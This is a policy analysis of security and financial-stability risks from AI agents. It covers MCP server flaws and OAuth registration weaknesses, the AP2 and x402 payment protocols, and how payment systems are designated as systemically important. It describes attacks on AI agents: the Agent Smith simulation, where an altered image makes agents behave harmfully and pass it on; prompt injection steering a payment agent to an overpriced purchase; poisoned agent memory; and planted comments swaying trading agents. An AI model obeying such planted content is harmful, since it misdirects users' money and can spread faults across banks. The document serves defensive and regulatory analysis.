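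Hirschberg (2026), in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, argues that OX singled out MCP for publicity. Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which also sells security software. Many ordinary developer tools run commands from configuration files, and some ask for less permission than MCP hosts do. For example, a project opened in the code editor VS Code can run a command on the user's computer through its container settings without the user's approval. Hirschberg concedes that coding agents make all these tools riskier, because the tools' designers assumed a person would look at the configuration file before anything ran.

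Anthropic is right that the SDKs must be able to start local programs, since developers use them to do that. OX's proposal to make the SDKs accept only commands from an approved list would help less than OX expects. It is meant to protect every product built on the SDKs, but developers commonly start MCP servers with npx, a tool for downloading and running packages, and a list that includes npx permits almost anything. OX itself used npx to get around one product's list.

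But Anthropic's answer leaves thousands of developers to solve the same problem separately, and OX showed that many of them had failed. Hirschberg points to a better option, which the tool direnv already uses. Direnv asks for approval again whenever the contents of the configuration file change, so an agent cannot quietly alter a command that its user has approved. MCP's maintainers could build this into the SDKs, although each product would still have to adopt the new version. The maintainers also have a sensible procedure for flaws that several SDKs share. Those who receive a report check the other SDKs and try to release the fixes together. But nobody outside the project can require them to treat MCP's current design as such a flaw.

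### Login flaws in remote servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers using two search engines for internet-connected machines. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of these open servers that the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

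Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. The application normally has to register with the login service first and provide the address where the service should send the user's access code. Because MCP has so many clients, many servers offer dynamic client registration, which lets applications register automatically. An attacker can register an application with the attacker's own address. If a user then follows the attacker's link and approves the request, the service sends the code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the user's account.

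Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found that 115 (96.6%) had at least one flaw in this registration method. In 114 cases, the server accepted any address from an anonymous applicant.

That percentage describes a small and unusual group. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. The researchers removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 573 that they could not test and seven that behaved abnormally. The untestable group included 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which are probably better protected than the rest. The remaining 119 are about 1.5% of the live servers, and all of them offer dynamic registration. The result therefore shows that developers who adopt dynamic registration usually leave it open, not that 96.6% of all MCP servers have this flaw.

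Dynamic registration is also largely meant to accept unknown applications, so security depends heavily on whether the user can see where the code will go. On 72 of the 119 servers, the approval page did not show this. The researchers stopped before taking over any real accounts and reported their findings to the companies. Nine of the vulnerabilities received numbers in the public CVE catalogue. Ordinary websites aren't obviously better. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, who tested 100 OAuth providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed.

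The specification probably contributed to the problem. In March 2025 it required OAuth for logins to remote servers and recommended dynamic registration. In November 2025 it made dynamic registration a fallback, but this did not change servers that already used it. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical from economic obstacles to adding security later, and both apply here. An operator who turns off open registration may lock out clients that support nothing else, and has little reason to go first.

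Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI flagged were exploitable. Trend Micro estimates that 600 to 1,650 of the servers, or 3.1% to 8.6%, have an exploitable flaw. It also found signs of AI-generated code in 42.6% of the vulnerable servers that its staff classified by hand, more than it expected from the share of such servers overall. This fits the worry that coding agents repeat mistakes across unrelated companies, but it is only a correlation and does not show that the servers share a mistake.

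### Experiments on spread between agents

None of the four incidents involved one agent infecting another, but researchers have made this happen in simulations. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. In each round, the agents met in random pairs. One agent took an image from its memory and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers gave one agent an image they had altered to make any agent holding it behave harmfully and pass it on. Almost all the agents eventually became infected.

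The researchers describe the spread with a simple model from epidemiology. Let *p* be the share of agents that are infected, *β* the chance that an infected agent that asks a question infects a healthy partner, and *γ* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

change in *p* per round ≈ *β* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / 2 − *γ* × *p*

The formula divides by two because only half of the agents ask questions in each round. When few agents are infected, 1 − *p* is close to one, so the infection grows only if *β* is more than twice *γ*. For instance, if 80% of such contacts cause an infection, the outbreak dies out once agents have at least a 40% chance of recovering each round. Defenders can therefore stop an outbreak without blocking every infection, as long as they clean up infected agents quickly enough. This may be difficult with agents that remember things between sessions.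 Wibowo and Polyzos warn that an attacker can plant a malicious record in an agent's long-term memory and trigger it later.

Smaller teams resemble current business use more closely. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made agents in such teams produce errors while the teams wrote code, solved mathematics problems, and translated and evaluated texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that also communicated with each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. The damage from the same kind of fault therefore depended heavily on which agents communicated with each other, and a supervising agent seemed to help.

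Both experiments use older models, and the *Agent Smith* network is much more uniform than anything companies run today. Its agents share one model, interact at random and keep whatever images they receive. Most deployed agents instead call tools, and MCP hosts are supposed to isolate the tools' servers from one another. An image that compromises one model may also fail against others.

However, pairing agents at random could understate one risk in real networks. An attacker who controls a popular server can send a malicious instruction directly to thousands of agents, without any agent infecting another. GitGuardian lists this as one of the ways an attacker could have used Smithery's servers. The experiments are therefore most relevant to networks in which agents routinely delegate work to strangers, as A2A's designers intend. They provide little evidence about how likely an outbreak is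 among today's MCP users.

### Who had to report the failures

The public learned of all four failures because a security company chose to publish. There is no sign that anyone had a legal duty to report the underlying flaws to a public authority. The EU's data protection law may have applied to some victims, since at the time it gave organisations 72 hours to report most personal data breaches. But that period starts only when the organisation learns of the breach, so it would not have started for a company that did not know its emails were leaking. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. That duty was due to start only in September 2026, and it would not cover a flaw like Smithery's, which nobody is known to have exploited.

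The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if companies had to report incidents. Koi and OX have commercial reasons to look for alarming flaws, but little reason to spend months counting who was harmed.

### Which failures came close to being systemic

| Failure | Size | Spread beyond direct users | Ease of switching | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
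| Postmark copy | About 1,600 downloads | Stolen emails could unlock other accounts | Easy | One package |
| ClawHub | At least 341 malicious skills, thousands of downloads | Stolen passwords could do the same | Easy | Mostly one campaign |
| Smithery | Over 3,000 hosted servers | Possible access to hundreds of services | Easy to leave, slow to replace stolen keys | One credential |
| MCP libraries | 7,374 vulnerable public servers | None shown outside researchers' tests | Each product needs its own fix | One launch design |

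The Postmark copy was a local failure. It could hurt the people who had installed it, and perhaps their correspondents, but most MCP users had never installed it. The ClawHub campaign was larger but also essentially local, because it infected many people separately, each through a malicious skill they had chosen. OpenClaw users who avoided those skills could keep working.

Smithery and the MCP libraries each had a common-mode weakness, a single flaw that exposed many systems. At Smithery, one stolen credential could have compromised thousands of servers within hours. The libraries spread one risky design to many products, but an attacker would still have needed a way into each one. The open registration that Zhou and colleagues found is similar to the library flaw, because an attacker has to deceive each server's users separately.

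None of the four met the tests of systemic risk, because nobody has documented serious disruption across many firms. By comparison, the Morris worm disabled more than 6,000 computers in 1988, when the internet was still tiny, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

The nearest recent equivalent occurred on npm, a registry that wasn't built for agents. In September and November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 795 npm packages, including some from established companies such as Zapier and Postman. According to Hirschberg, it stole developers' credentials and used them to publish more malicious versions automatically. Many MCP servers reach their users through npm, which Microsoft owns through GitHub. An authority worried about registries that agents depend on would therefore have more reason to start with npm than with ClawHub or the official MCP registry.

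Smithery's failure was the closest of the four to the kind that financial supervisors try to prevent. A single company held access to thousands of customers' accounts, and an inspector could have asked why one credential gave access to them all. But Smithery was small enough that a bank or hospital could have done without it. A supervisor who required strict controls of every company that size would have to inspect a great many.

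## Agent payment protocols and the payment systems beneath them

Most agent payments settle in systems that authorities already oversee. But agent protocols determine which payments reach those systems, so a protocol failure could hurt banks even if every settlement system keeps running.

### How an AP2 payment runs

AP2 has two modes. In the first, the user sees the final basket and approves it. In the second, the user is absent, and the agent approves the basket under open mandates the user signed earlier. Google added the second mode in version 0.2 for purchases such as tickets that an agent should buy the moment they go on sale.

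Suppose the Manchester traveller signs open mandates for a Lisbon hotel at up to £400 and goes to bed. The agent finds a room for £380. The hotel signs the checkout, which fixes the room and the price, and asks for a mandate. Under the AP2 specification, the agent selects the open mandates whose limits fit this checkout and uses them to create closed mandates.

The agent sends the closed payment mandate to the credential provider, and to the card network if the payment uses one. If the mandate passes their checks, the agent receives a payment credential, which it gives to the hotel with the checkout mandate. The hotel confirms that this is the checkout it signed and asks its processor to charge the card. The processor accepts or rejects the charge and returns a signed receipt, and from then on the transaction is an ordinary card payment. Eco, a payments company, notes that either side can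 present the receipt in a dispute.

The signatures make it hard to alter a purchase afterwards. In UCP's extension for AP2, the checkout mandate contains the hotel's signed terms, and the signature on the mandate also covers the hotel's signature, so changing £380 to £480 would invalidate a signature. But valid signatures are weak evidence that the agent chose well, because they would also be valid if a prompt injection had steered it to an overpriced hotel within the limits.

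AP2 also does not specify how an agent chooses between mandates when a user has signed, for example, one for travel and another for groceries, so the agent's maker must decide. Its rule against using the same authority twice applies to the shopping agent, the component an attacker is most likely to control. A careful credential provider would therefore keep its own running total for each mandate.

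Mandates cap what each user can lose, but not the total across users. If a faulty update to a popular shopping agent made it overspend by £50 for each of a million users, all within their limits, they would lose £50 million in total, and every payment would pass AP2's checks.

### x402 and the card networks' schemes

x402 is designed for smaller purchases between programs. It takes its name from a web status code, 402, which means "payment required". An agent asks a server for a piece of data, and the server replies with payment instructions. The agent then authorises a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. A service called a facilitator verifies and settles the payment, and the server sends the data. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that this suits purchases that are too small for a contract or an invoice. An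 agent that needs one query cannot wait for a purchasing department to open a vendor account.

The card networks' schemes focus on identifying agents to merchants. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses cryptographic signatures to confirm that an agent is authentic, and gives the merchant the account and payment details, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Payments* (2025). Mastercard has a similar scheme and has worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of what the user authorised. Representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is building payment specifications on this log and AP2.

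| Scheme | Main purpose | How the money moves | Who could block a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Proves what the user authorised | Cards, or stablecoins through an x402 extension | The credential provider, for its own customers |
| x402 | Lets a program pay for a single web request | Stablecoins | The facilitator, for payments it handles |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | Identify agents to merchants | Cards | The network, at all its merchants |

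There is little good evidence on how much agents spend. Davidovic and Tourpe give no total. Visa's *Payment platforms and infrastructure* reports that 77% of acquirers, the firms that handle card payments for merchants, are waiting for clearer demand before they expand. Visa wants agent payments to grow, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this hesitation. Stein's count of 1,578 servers that can make payments measures what is available to agents rather than how much they spend.

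Public blockchains record stablecoin transfers, but the records don't show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made a transfer, or whether one person was on both sides. A reliable total of agent payments would require data from card networks, facilitators and banks, and a supervisor could reasonably start by asking them for it.

### The IMF's three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe's IMF note divides an agent payment into three layers. In the intent layer, which includes MCP and A2A, the agent works out what the user wants, searches and negotiates. The authorisation layer checks fixed conditions, such as whether the merchant is allowed and the amount is within the limit. It includes AP2 and older controls such as sanctions screening.

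The settlement layer moves money with legal finality. It includes card networks' clearing engines, instant payment systems, and real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, in which banks pay each other one transaction at a time, usually through accounts at the central bank. The Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures (PFMI) apply to a system in this layer only if it counts as financial market infrastructure, and they do not apply to the agent protocols above it.

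The model is a design recommendation that existing products don't always follow. The note itself classifies x402 as spanning authorisation and settlement. It also accepts that agents could do some jobs within the settlement layer, such as reconciling records, but advises against this because certainty about what has settled matters more than the efficiency gained.

The separation between agent payment protocols and the payment systems beneath them contains some failures well. If every AP2 service went down, Visa and the banks would still settle payments that people make themselves. If an agent tried to pay an invented merchant that was not on the user's list, the authorisation layer would reject the payment.

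However, the separation does little to stop payments that are individually valid but harmful together. The authorisation layer checks each payment against its own mandate, and the settlement layer executes whatever passes. Davidovic and Tourpe write that separating the layers shifts attention from whether individual transactions are correct to how the whole system behaves, and they list agents that pay at similar times as a possible source of liquidity stress. They also recommend human approval for large or risky payments, but note that waiting for approval could delay payments that other banks are counting on.

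### When valid payments arrive in the wrong order

Banks in an RTGS system fund much of what they pay from what they have already received that day. The money a bank needs at the start is the largest gap that opens between the two:

liquidity needed = the highest value during the day of (total paid so far − total received so far)

Suppose a bank sends 100 payments of £1 million and receives 100 payments of £1 million in a day. If they alternate, starting with a payment out, the bank needs only £1 million on hand. If agents make the bank pay everything before it receives anything, it needs £100 million, even though in both cases every payment is valid and the bank ends the day where it started. If only 20 of the outgoing payments move to the start of the day and the rest still alternate with receipts, the bank needs £21 million.

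This example is extreme because it ignores the other banks. Every payment one bank makes is a receipt for another, so if agents at all banks pay early, receipts also arrive early and the need for liquidity may barely rise. Problems are more likely when the shift is uneven across banks, for instance because a popular agent's users mostly hold accounts at one bank. They are also likely when every bank waits for the others to pay first.

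Card payments are less exposed, because banks settle them net. A million shopping agents that all buy at nine in the morning could leave the net amounts unchanged. The greater risk comes from agents that banks and company treasurers use to time large payments, and from agents that move savings between banks. Davidovic and Tourpe expect some agents to sweep customers' money continuously into whichever account pays the most interest.

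### Aldasoro and Desai's experiments

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025), of the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, tested whether a general-purpose model could do a bank cash manager's job. They told OpenAI's o3 to act as a cash manager and gave it three small problems, with no special training and no explanation of how the payment system works. They ran each problem ten times, in a fresh session each time.

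| Problem | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next period. | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10, with a $1 and a $2 payment waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send the $1 and hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must decide how much liquidity to set aside, at a cost of 1.5%, for three periods with likely receipts and a likely urgent payment. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

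The answer to the first problem did not change when Aldasoro and Desai replaced "urgent" with other words or changed the amounts from dollars to billions of dollars. When they lowered the chance of the urgent payment, all ten runs still delayed the small payments at 0.5%, and seven did at 0.1%.

Aldasoro and Desai interpret this as a clear precautionary motive, but it could equally be excessive caution. If the bank can neither borrow nor send part of the urgent payment, holding back $2 to protect $10 against a 0.5% chance makes sense only if each dollar of urgent delay costs more than 40 times as much as each dollar of ordinary delay, since 0.005 × 10 × 40 = 2. The prompt didn't include these costs, so the answer isn't strictly wrong, but a human cash manager would probably want to know them.

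The usual answer to the second problem, sending the $1 payment, is a mistake. It leaves the bank with $9, so the bank can make the urgent payment only if the expected $2 arrives. Sending the $2 payment instead would leave $8, and the expected $2 would still be enough, so the bank could have cleared twice as much for the same risk. Aldasoro and Desai concede that the choice was "not fully optimal". The only different answer, from one run, was to hold both payments, which at least protected the urgent one.

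Setting aside $5 in the third problem is sensible because it covers everything if both expected receipts arrive. But in its reasoning, the model estimated the risk of having to borrow at 0.045%, apparently by assuming that both receipts would have to fail. One missing receipt is enough to leave the bank $5 short. If the events are independent, the probabilities in the prompt give a risk of about 1.8%, which is 40 times the model's estimate.

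The runs therefore show that the model was consistent, but not that it was right. A consistent mistake is more dangerous if many banks use the same model. In another exercise, an agent running on GPT-5 completed a questionnaire that included a case with several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help with suspicious cases like this one.

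In the working paper's abstract, Aldasoro and Desai say that the agent "closely replicates" prudent practice. They are more cautious in the abstract of the journal version, published in July 2026, where they call the recommendations "broadly consistent" with such practice and suggest that models may assist with routine decisions. Models have improved a great deal since o3, and newer ones would probably get the arithmetic right.

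The experiments involve one agent that considers only its own bank's costs, so even with better arithmetic they would not show what happens when many banks use such agents. For example, two banks might each have $10, owe two $1 payments to the other, and face a small chance of an urgent $10 payment. If both send the small payments, each gets its $2 back and can still make the urgent one. If both follow the model's usual rule, all four payments are late and neither bank is any safer. The model might choose differently if the prompt described the other bank, but Aldasoro and Desai leave interaction to future work. *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has since taken up the subject.

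### Bank runs and markets with many similar agents

The closest experiments on groups of agents come from other parts of finance. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor reported its probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew. The bank paid from cash first and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakened it, but it could survive if enough depositors stayed.

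In 35 runs across seven models, the bank failed 77% of the time, and with four of the models it failed every time. Nobody had told the agents to cause trouble, and each withdrawal was a reasonable way to protect one depositor's money. In the IMF's terms, all these withdrawals would have passed authorisation.

Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank's finances near the point where depositors' choices decide whether it fails, so the failure rate is not a forecast. The agents also could not communicate. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving, the failure rate fell to 26%. This is encouraging for anyone designing rules for agents, because the improvement required no change to the models.

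Using models from different companies may not help banks avoid such correlated behaviour. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that a gap between price and true value would explain. They then measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched between each pair of models. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs.

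This matters because independent errors cancel out in a large group and shared errors do not. If each of *N* agents has error variance *σ*² and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² / *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, the second term was about half of a single model's variance. The comparison between companies is shaky, though, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and so aren't independent.

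Acting alike is not always harmful. In a simulated market with accurate information, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when all the agents read comments claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25% to 30%, pricing errors in all-model markets rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly reflects agents following instructions. The comparable danger for payments would be thousands of savings agents simultaneously reading a false report that a bank had failed. Neither study simulated a payment system, so the size of the effect there is unclear.

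### The Financial Stability Board's consultation and JPMorgan's response

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. According to Gong, the proposed practices cover governance across an organisation and over an AI system's lifetime. The FSB asked respondents whether the practices properly balance the risks common to all AI against those of newer forms such as agents, and whether they are flexible enough for future developments. The FSB had already warned in 2024 that AI could make finance more vulnerable through dependence on third parties and the concentration of service providers.

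The FSB's approach relies on each institution to govern its own agents. JPMorgan Chase supports this in its July 2026 response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but points out that many of the proposed practices assume a firm can get enough information to evaluate its agents. If an agent comes from an outside supplier, that depends on what the supplier is willing and able to disclose. JPMorgan therefore wants authorities to expect baseline controls and adequate transparency from third parties as well.

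JPMorgan Chase also wants banks to work out what would happen if a model provider, data source or tool server, including MCP servers, failed, slowed down or changed its behaviour after an update. It says that if agents come to support critical services, banks should extend their existing resilience planning to MCP servers, with thresholds for pausing the agent and manual processes to fall back on. JPMorgan Chase describes this as preparation for more advanced future uses, which fits the view that adoption is early.

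JPMorgan has an interest in this debate, since it asks for minimum expectations of technology suppliers while opposing uniform controls for banks. It is probably still right about suppliers. If the largest bank in the United States sees a problem with getting information from them, a small bank negotiating alone is unlikely to do better.

Rules for individual banks still don't address how the banks' plans affect one another. Ten banks that rely on the same tool server could each sensibly plan to pause their agents and process payments by hand if it failed. Each bank would protect itself, but each would also wait longer for the others to pay. An authority that could see all ten plans would notice this problem, which no bank could see from its own plan alone.

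### Is agent-to-agent finance market infrastructure?

Gong argues that finance between agents should be treated as emerging market infrastructure. In Gong's view, infrastructure moves money and also provides the finality, common standards, risk controls and records that let strangers trust each other's obligations. Existing systems attach these to accounts and legal persons, but an agent may work for one firm, run on a second firm's model, pay from a third firm's wallet and buy data from a fourth. The firm it works for stays legally responsible but may be unable to reconstruct why a payment happened.

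Gong proposes making infrastructure "agent-aware", so that it records which agent acted, for whom, under which mandate and with which tools. An "evidence envelope" for each payment would tie the mandate and budget to the price quote, the transfer and proof of delivery. AP2's mandates and receipts already provide part of this, but no common standard covers the whole chain.

This argument is partly convincing, because financial firms already depend substantially on outside suppliers for AI. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which third parties supplied a third of financial firms' AI uses, and the top three model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named. Agents could deepen this dependence because they may choose and pay suppliers themselves.

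But Gong uses "infrastructure" more broadly than the PFMI do, to include custodians and messaging networks. AP2 produces useful receipts, but it does not clear, settle or officially record payments. Gong's evidence also suggests that much of this infrastructure is barely used. Studies of ERC-8004, a blockchain-based registry standard for agents, found that many registrations were placeholders with no active agent. Gong says that x402 is not yet a regulated payment system and expects agents to reach large-scale settlement between banks only in the longer term.

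The opposite view is that existing rules on settlement and payment firms are enough. The best argument for it is that agents' money still has to pass through firms that authorities already regulate. Central banks can see payments bunching or stalling in the systems they run. Some large-value systems already require members to send a set share of their payments by set times, and this works whether a person or an agent is delaying the payments. Bank supervisors also require banks to hold liquid assets against sudden withdrawals. Visa reports that nearly 95% of acquirers think existing infrastructure can evolve to handle agents, but this is weak evidence that the rules are adequate, because acquirers earn money from the present system and were giving an opinion about technology.

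Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues warn in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that laws built around human decisions may not suit agents. One reason, according to Davidovic and Tourpe, is that most payment laws are written for cases where an account holder, or a legally recognised representative, authorises each payment order, whereas an agent's user approves a range of future payments. Liquidity rules may also be designed for depositors who move money at human speed. These are good reasons to amend payment law and banking rules, but supervising AP2 like a clearing house would solve neither problem.

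On present evidence, the existing supervisory perimeter is roughly in the right place, though x402 is the most likely exception. Its facilitators verify and settle payments for many parties, so a very large one could come to resemble a payment system in substance, and it would have an operator that an authority could designate. Supervisors should therefore monitor the volume of payments through each facilitator more closely than the number of developers who adopt the protocol.

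## How payment systems and clearing houses are designated as systemically important

Authorities could designate a very large x402 facilitator as a payment system only if its business fits the legal definition of one. In the United States, that definition is in Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate payment, clearing and settlement systems as systemically important. The ECB makes similar decisions for the euro area but relies more on numerical thresholds.

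### The American definition of a financial market utility

Title VIII applies to "financial market utilities". Under the U.S. Code's *§ 5462. Definitions*, a utility is a person or company that manages or operates a multilateral system for transferring, clearing or settling payments, securities or other financial transactions. The transactions must be among financial institutions, or between financial institutions and the operator.

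The statute defines "financial institution" to include banks, insurers, brokers and any other company that engages in activities that are financial in nature or incidental to finance, so a payments start-up could count. It exempts stock exchanges and several other trading venues for the activities that already require them to register with a regulator.

Under Title VIII, a utility is systemically important if its failure could cause serious liquidity or credit problems to spread among financial institutions or markets, and so threaten the stability of the US financial system. The test counts only harm to the financial system, so an outage that stopped every hospital pharmacy in Ohio from filling prescriptions would not meet it unless the outage also threatened financial stability in this way.

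### How the Council decides

The U.S. Code's *§ 5463. Designation of systemic importance* gives the Council four factors to consider: the total value of the transactions a utility processes, its exposure to its counterparties (what it could lose if they fail to pay), its links with other systems, and the effect its failure would have on critical markets and institutions. The Council may also consider anything else it finds appropriate, and the statute gives no numbers or weights for the factors.

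Size and interconnection are therefore explicit factors. Substitutability matters only indirectly, since a failure does less damage when users can switch to another service. Designation is poorly suited to common-mode failure, because the Council assesses one utility at a time and the danger may come from a component that many small services share.

A designation needs yes votes from two-thirds of the serving members, including the chair, the Treasury Secretary. With all ten voting seats filled, that means seven votes. The Council's rule, in the eCFR's *§ 1320.13 Council determination regarding systemic importance*, requires the same majority to propose a designation, so the Council has to vote twice.

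Before the final vote, the Council must consult the Federal Reserve and the utility's main regulator. It must also notify the utility, which then has 30 days to request a hearing. The hearing takes place within 30 days of the request, and the Council must announce its decision and findings of fact within 60 days of the hearing. The process therefore takes up to four months from the notice, unless the Council extends the deadlines. In an emergency, two-thirds of the members can waive the notice and hearing, but they must tell the utility within 24 hours.

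The Council can designate a utility that is only "likely to become" systemically important. It must withdraw a designation once a utility no longer meets the standard.

### The eight designated utilities

In July 2012 the Council designated eight utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* notes that there have been eight ever since.

| Kind of system | Designated utilities | How its failure could spread |
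|---|---|---|
| Large-value payments | The Clearing House, which runs CHIPS | Banks that do not receive expected payments may be unable to make their own |
| Foreign exchange settlement | CLS Bank | A bank could pay out one currency and never receive the other |
| Central counterparties | Chicago Mercantile Exchange, ICE Clear Credit, Options Clearing Corporation, National Securities Clearing Corporation, Fixed Income Clearing Corporation | Traders on both sides are owed money by the same failed firm |
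| Securities depository | Depository Trust Company | Owners could not deliver their securities or use them as collateral |

CHIPS shows how the factors work together. It settled about $1.8 trillion a day in 2023, so it took roughly three weeks to move a sum equal to a year of American economic output. Its exposure to its members is limited because they put in money at the start of the day and CHIPS releases payments only when there are funds to cover them. But its links are extensive, and a failure would probably have very large effects. Banks could send the same payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's own system, but they would suddenly need far more cash, because Fedwire settles each payment in full while CHIPS offsets payments against each other.

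Visa and Mastercard are not among the eight, although both arguably meet the definition because they run systems that clear card payments among banks. The ECB, by contrast, identified Mastercard's clearing system as systemically important in 2020. An AP2 purchase by card in the United States therefore usually runs over a network that the Council has never designated.

### The euro area's thresholds

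The ECB's current regulation on systemically important payment systems took effect on 3 August 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Regulation (EU) 2025/1355 of the ECB on oversight requirements*, 2025). It replaced a regulation from 2014. The current regulation covers large-value and retail systems, whether a central bank or a private company operates them (A&O Shearman, *Regulation (EU) 2025/1355 on oversight of systemically important payment systems*, 2025).

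A system qualifies if it meets at least two of these four criteria over a calendar year:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Value | More than €10 billion of euro payments a day on average |
| Market share, by number of payments | 15% of all euro payments in the EU, or 5% of cross-border euro payments in the EU, or 75% of euro payments in one euro-area country |
| Cross-border activity | Five or more countries, and at least 33% of the system's own euro payments |
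| Links | Other financial market infrastructures settle through it |

These figures come from the 2014 regulation and its amendments. In the consultation draft of the new regulation, the European Central Bank (2024) explained new rules on foreign companies' branches, cyber resilience and outsourcing, but gave no reason to change the thresholds, so they probably still apply.

The draft also lets the ECB identify a system without using the thresholds, by a more flexible method that considers its size, complexity and substitutability. A system normally keeps its status until it fails to meet the criteria in two consecutive reviews, so a single slow year doesn't change its legal position. The operator of a newly identified system has a year to comply.

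The euro area, like the United States, needs a party it can hold responsible for each system. The adopted text in the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea (2025), the Spanish edition of the EU's official journal, requires the ECB to identify an operator for each system. The operator should be a legal entity in the euro area. The draft makes an exception for branches of foreign companies.

### Applying the tests to agent services

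A specification like MCP fails both tests at the first step, before either authority would consider how many banks use it. LF Projects, the company that houses MCP, is a legal person, but it publishes a document rather than operating a system that settles payments. The ECB's draft defines a payment system as a formal arrangement among at least three participants, with common rules for executing transfer orders. MCP has common rules and thousands of participants, but it executes no transfer orders.

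A hosted registry has an operator and many parties use it at once, but it doesn't qualify as a utility because it supplies names and addresses instead of moving money. The definition can therefore exclude a service whose failure would cause the kind of harm Title VIII is meant to prevent. Suppose twenty large banks have agents that look up each other's payment details in one registry, and false entries send $5 billion to the wrong accounts. Several banks could be short of cash by evening. The registry could meet the test of systemic importance, but the Council could not designate it as a utility because other systems moved the money.

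Agent payment networks are harder to classify because the term covers several kinds of business. A company would clearly be a financial market utility if it let agents pay shops on behalf of customers at 40 banks and settled the net amounts among those banks each evening. An AP2 credential provider probably would not be one, because it checks mandates and leaves the transfer to a card network. An x402 facilitator helps settle payments, but the buyer and seller are often software companies, so the payments may not be among financial institutions.

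The table applies each factor as if the definitions were no obstacle.

| Factor | MCP-style specification | Hosted agent registry | Agent payment network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value processed | None | None | Unknown, probably small so far |
| Exposure to counterparties | None | None | Substantial if it nets payments among banks, slight if it never owes anyone money |
| Links with other systems | Many products follow the same design | Marketplaces and companies copy its entries | Banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers |
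| Effect of failure | A design flaw spreads as developers adopt it | Agents miss partners or reach false ones | Banks and merchants do not receive expected payments |
| Euro-area thresholds | No payments to count | No payments to count | Depends on the currency and number of payments |

Under the criteria in the last row, a payment network can qualify as systemically important even if it moves little money. Suppose there are 400 million payments in euros a day in the EU, and an agent payment network handles 60 million of them, or 15%. If the average payment is five cents, the network moves only €3 million a day, less than 1/3,000 of the value threshold. But it meets the market share criterion, and if a third of its payments cross borders among five countries, it also meets the cross-border criterion and therefore qualifies.

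If the same network used a dollar stablecoin, as many agent payments do, none of its payments would count toward the thresholds, even if it moved the equivalent of €20 billion a day. The thresholds count only euro payments. The ECB would have to rely on its more flexible method, if the network counted as a payment system at all. Numerical thresholds are predictable, but the ECB set these for systems that carry ordinary payments in euros.

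### Designating an activity instead of a company

Title VIII also lets the Council designate a payment, clearing or settlement activity, whereas an authority usually has to name the party it designates. The Federal Reserve and other financial regulators can then set risk-management standards for every financial institution that carries out the activity.

The U.S. Code lists "transmittal and storage of payment instructions" among the activities that can qualify. The Council could therefore try to designate the storage and checking of agents' payment mandates. If it succeeded, any financial institution that acted as an AP2 credential provider would have to meet the standards, whatever its size. Designating an activity seems to suit AP2 better than designating a utility, because AP2 has no central operator and many firms could perform the same function.

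But activity designation would not cover most of the agent layer. The activity must help to complete financial transactions, and the definition excludes quotes, order entry and negotiation, which make up much of what agents might do for each other in financial markets over A2A. Activity designation also covers only financial institutions. A registry that specialised in banks' payment details might count as one because its work is closely tied to finance, but a general registry that lists calendar tools would not. The Council appears never to have designated an activity, so it is unclear how broadly a court would let it interpret these terms.

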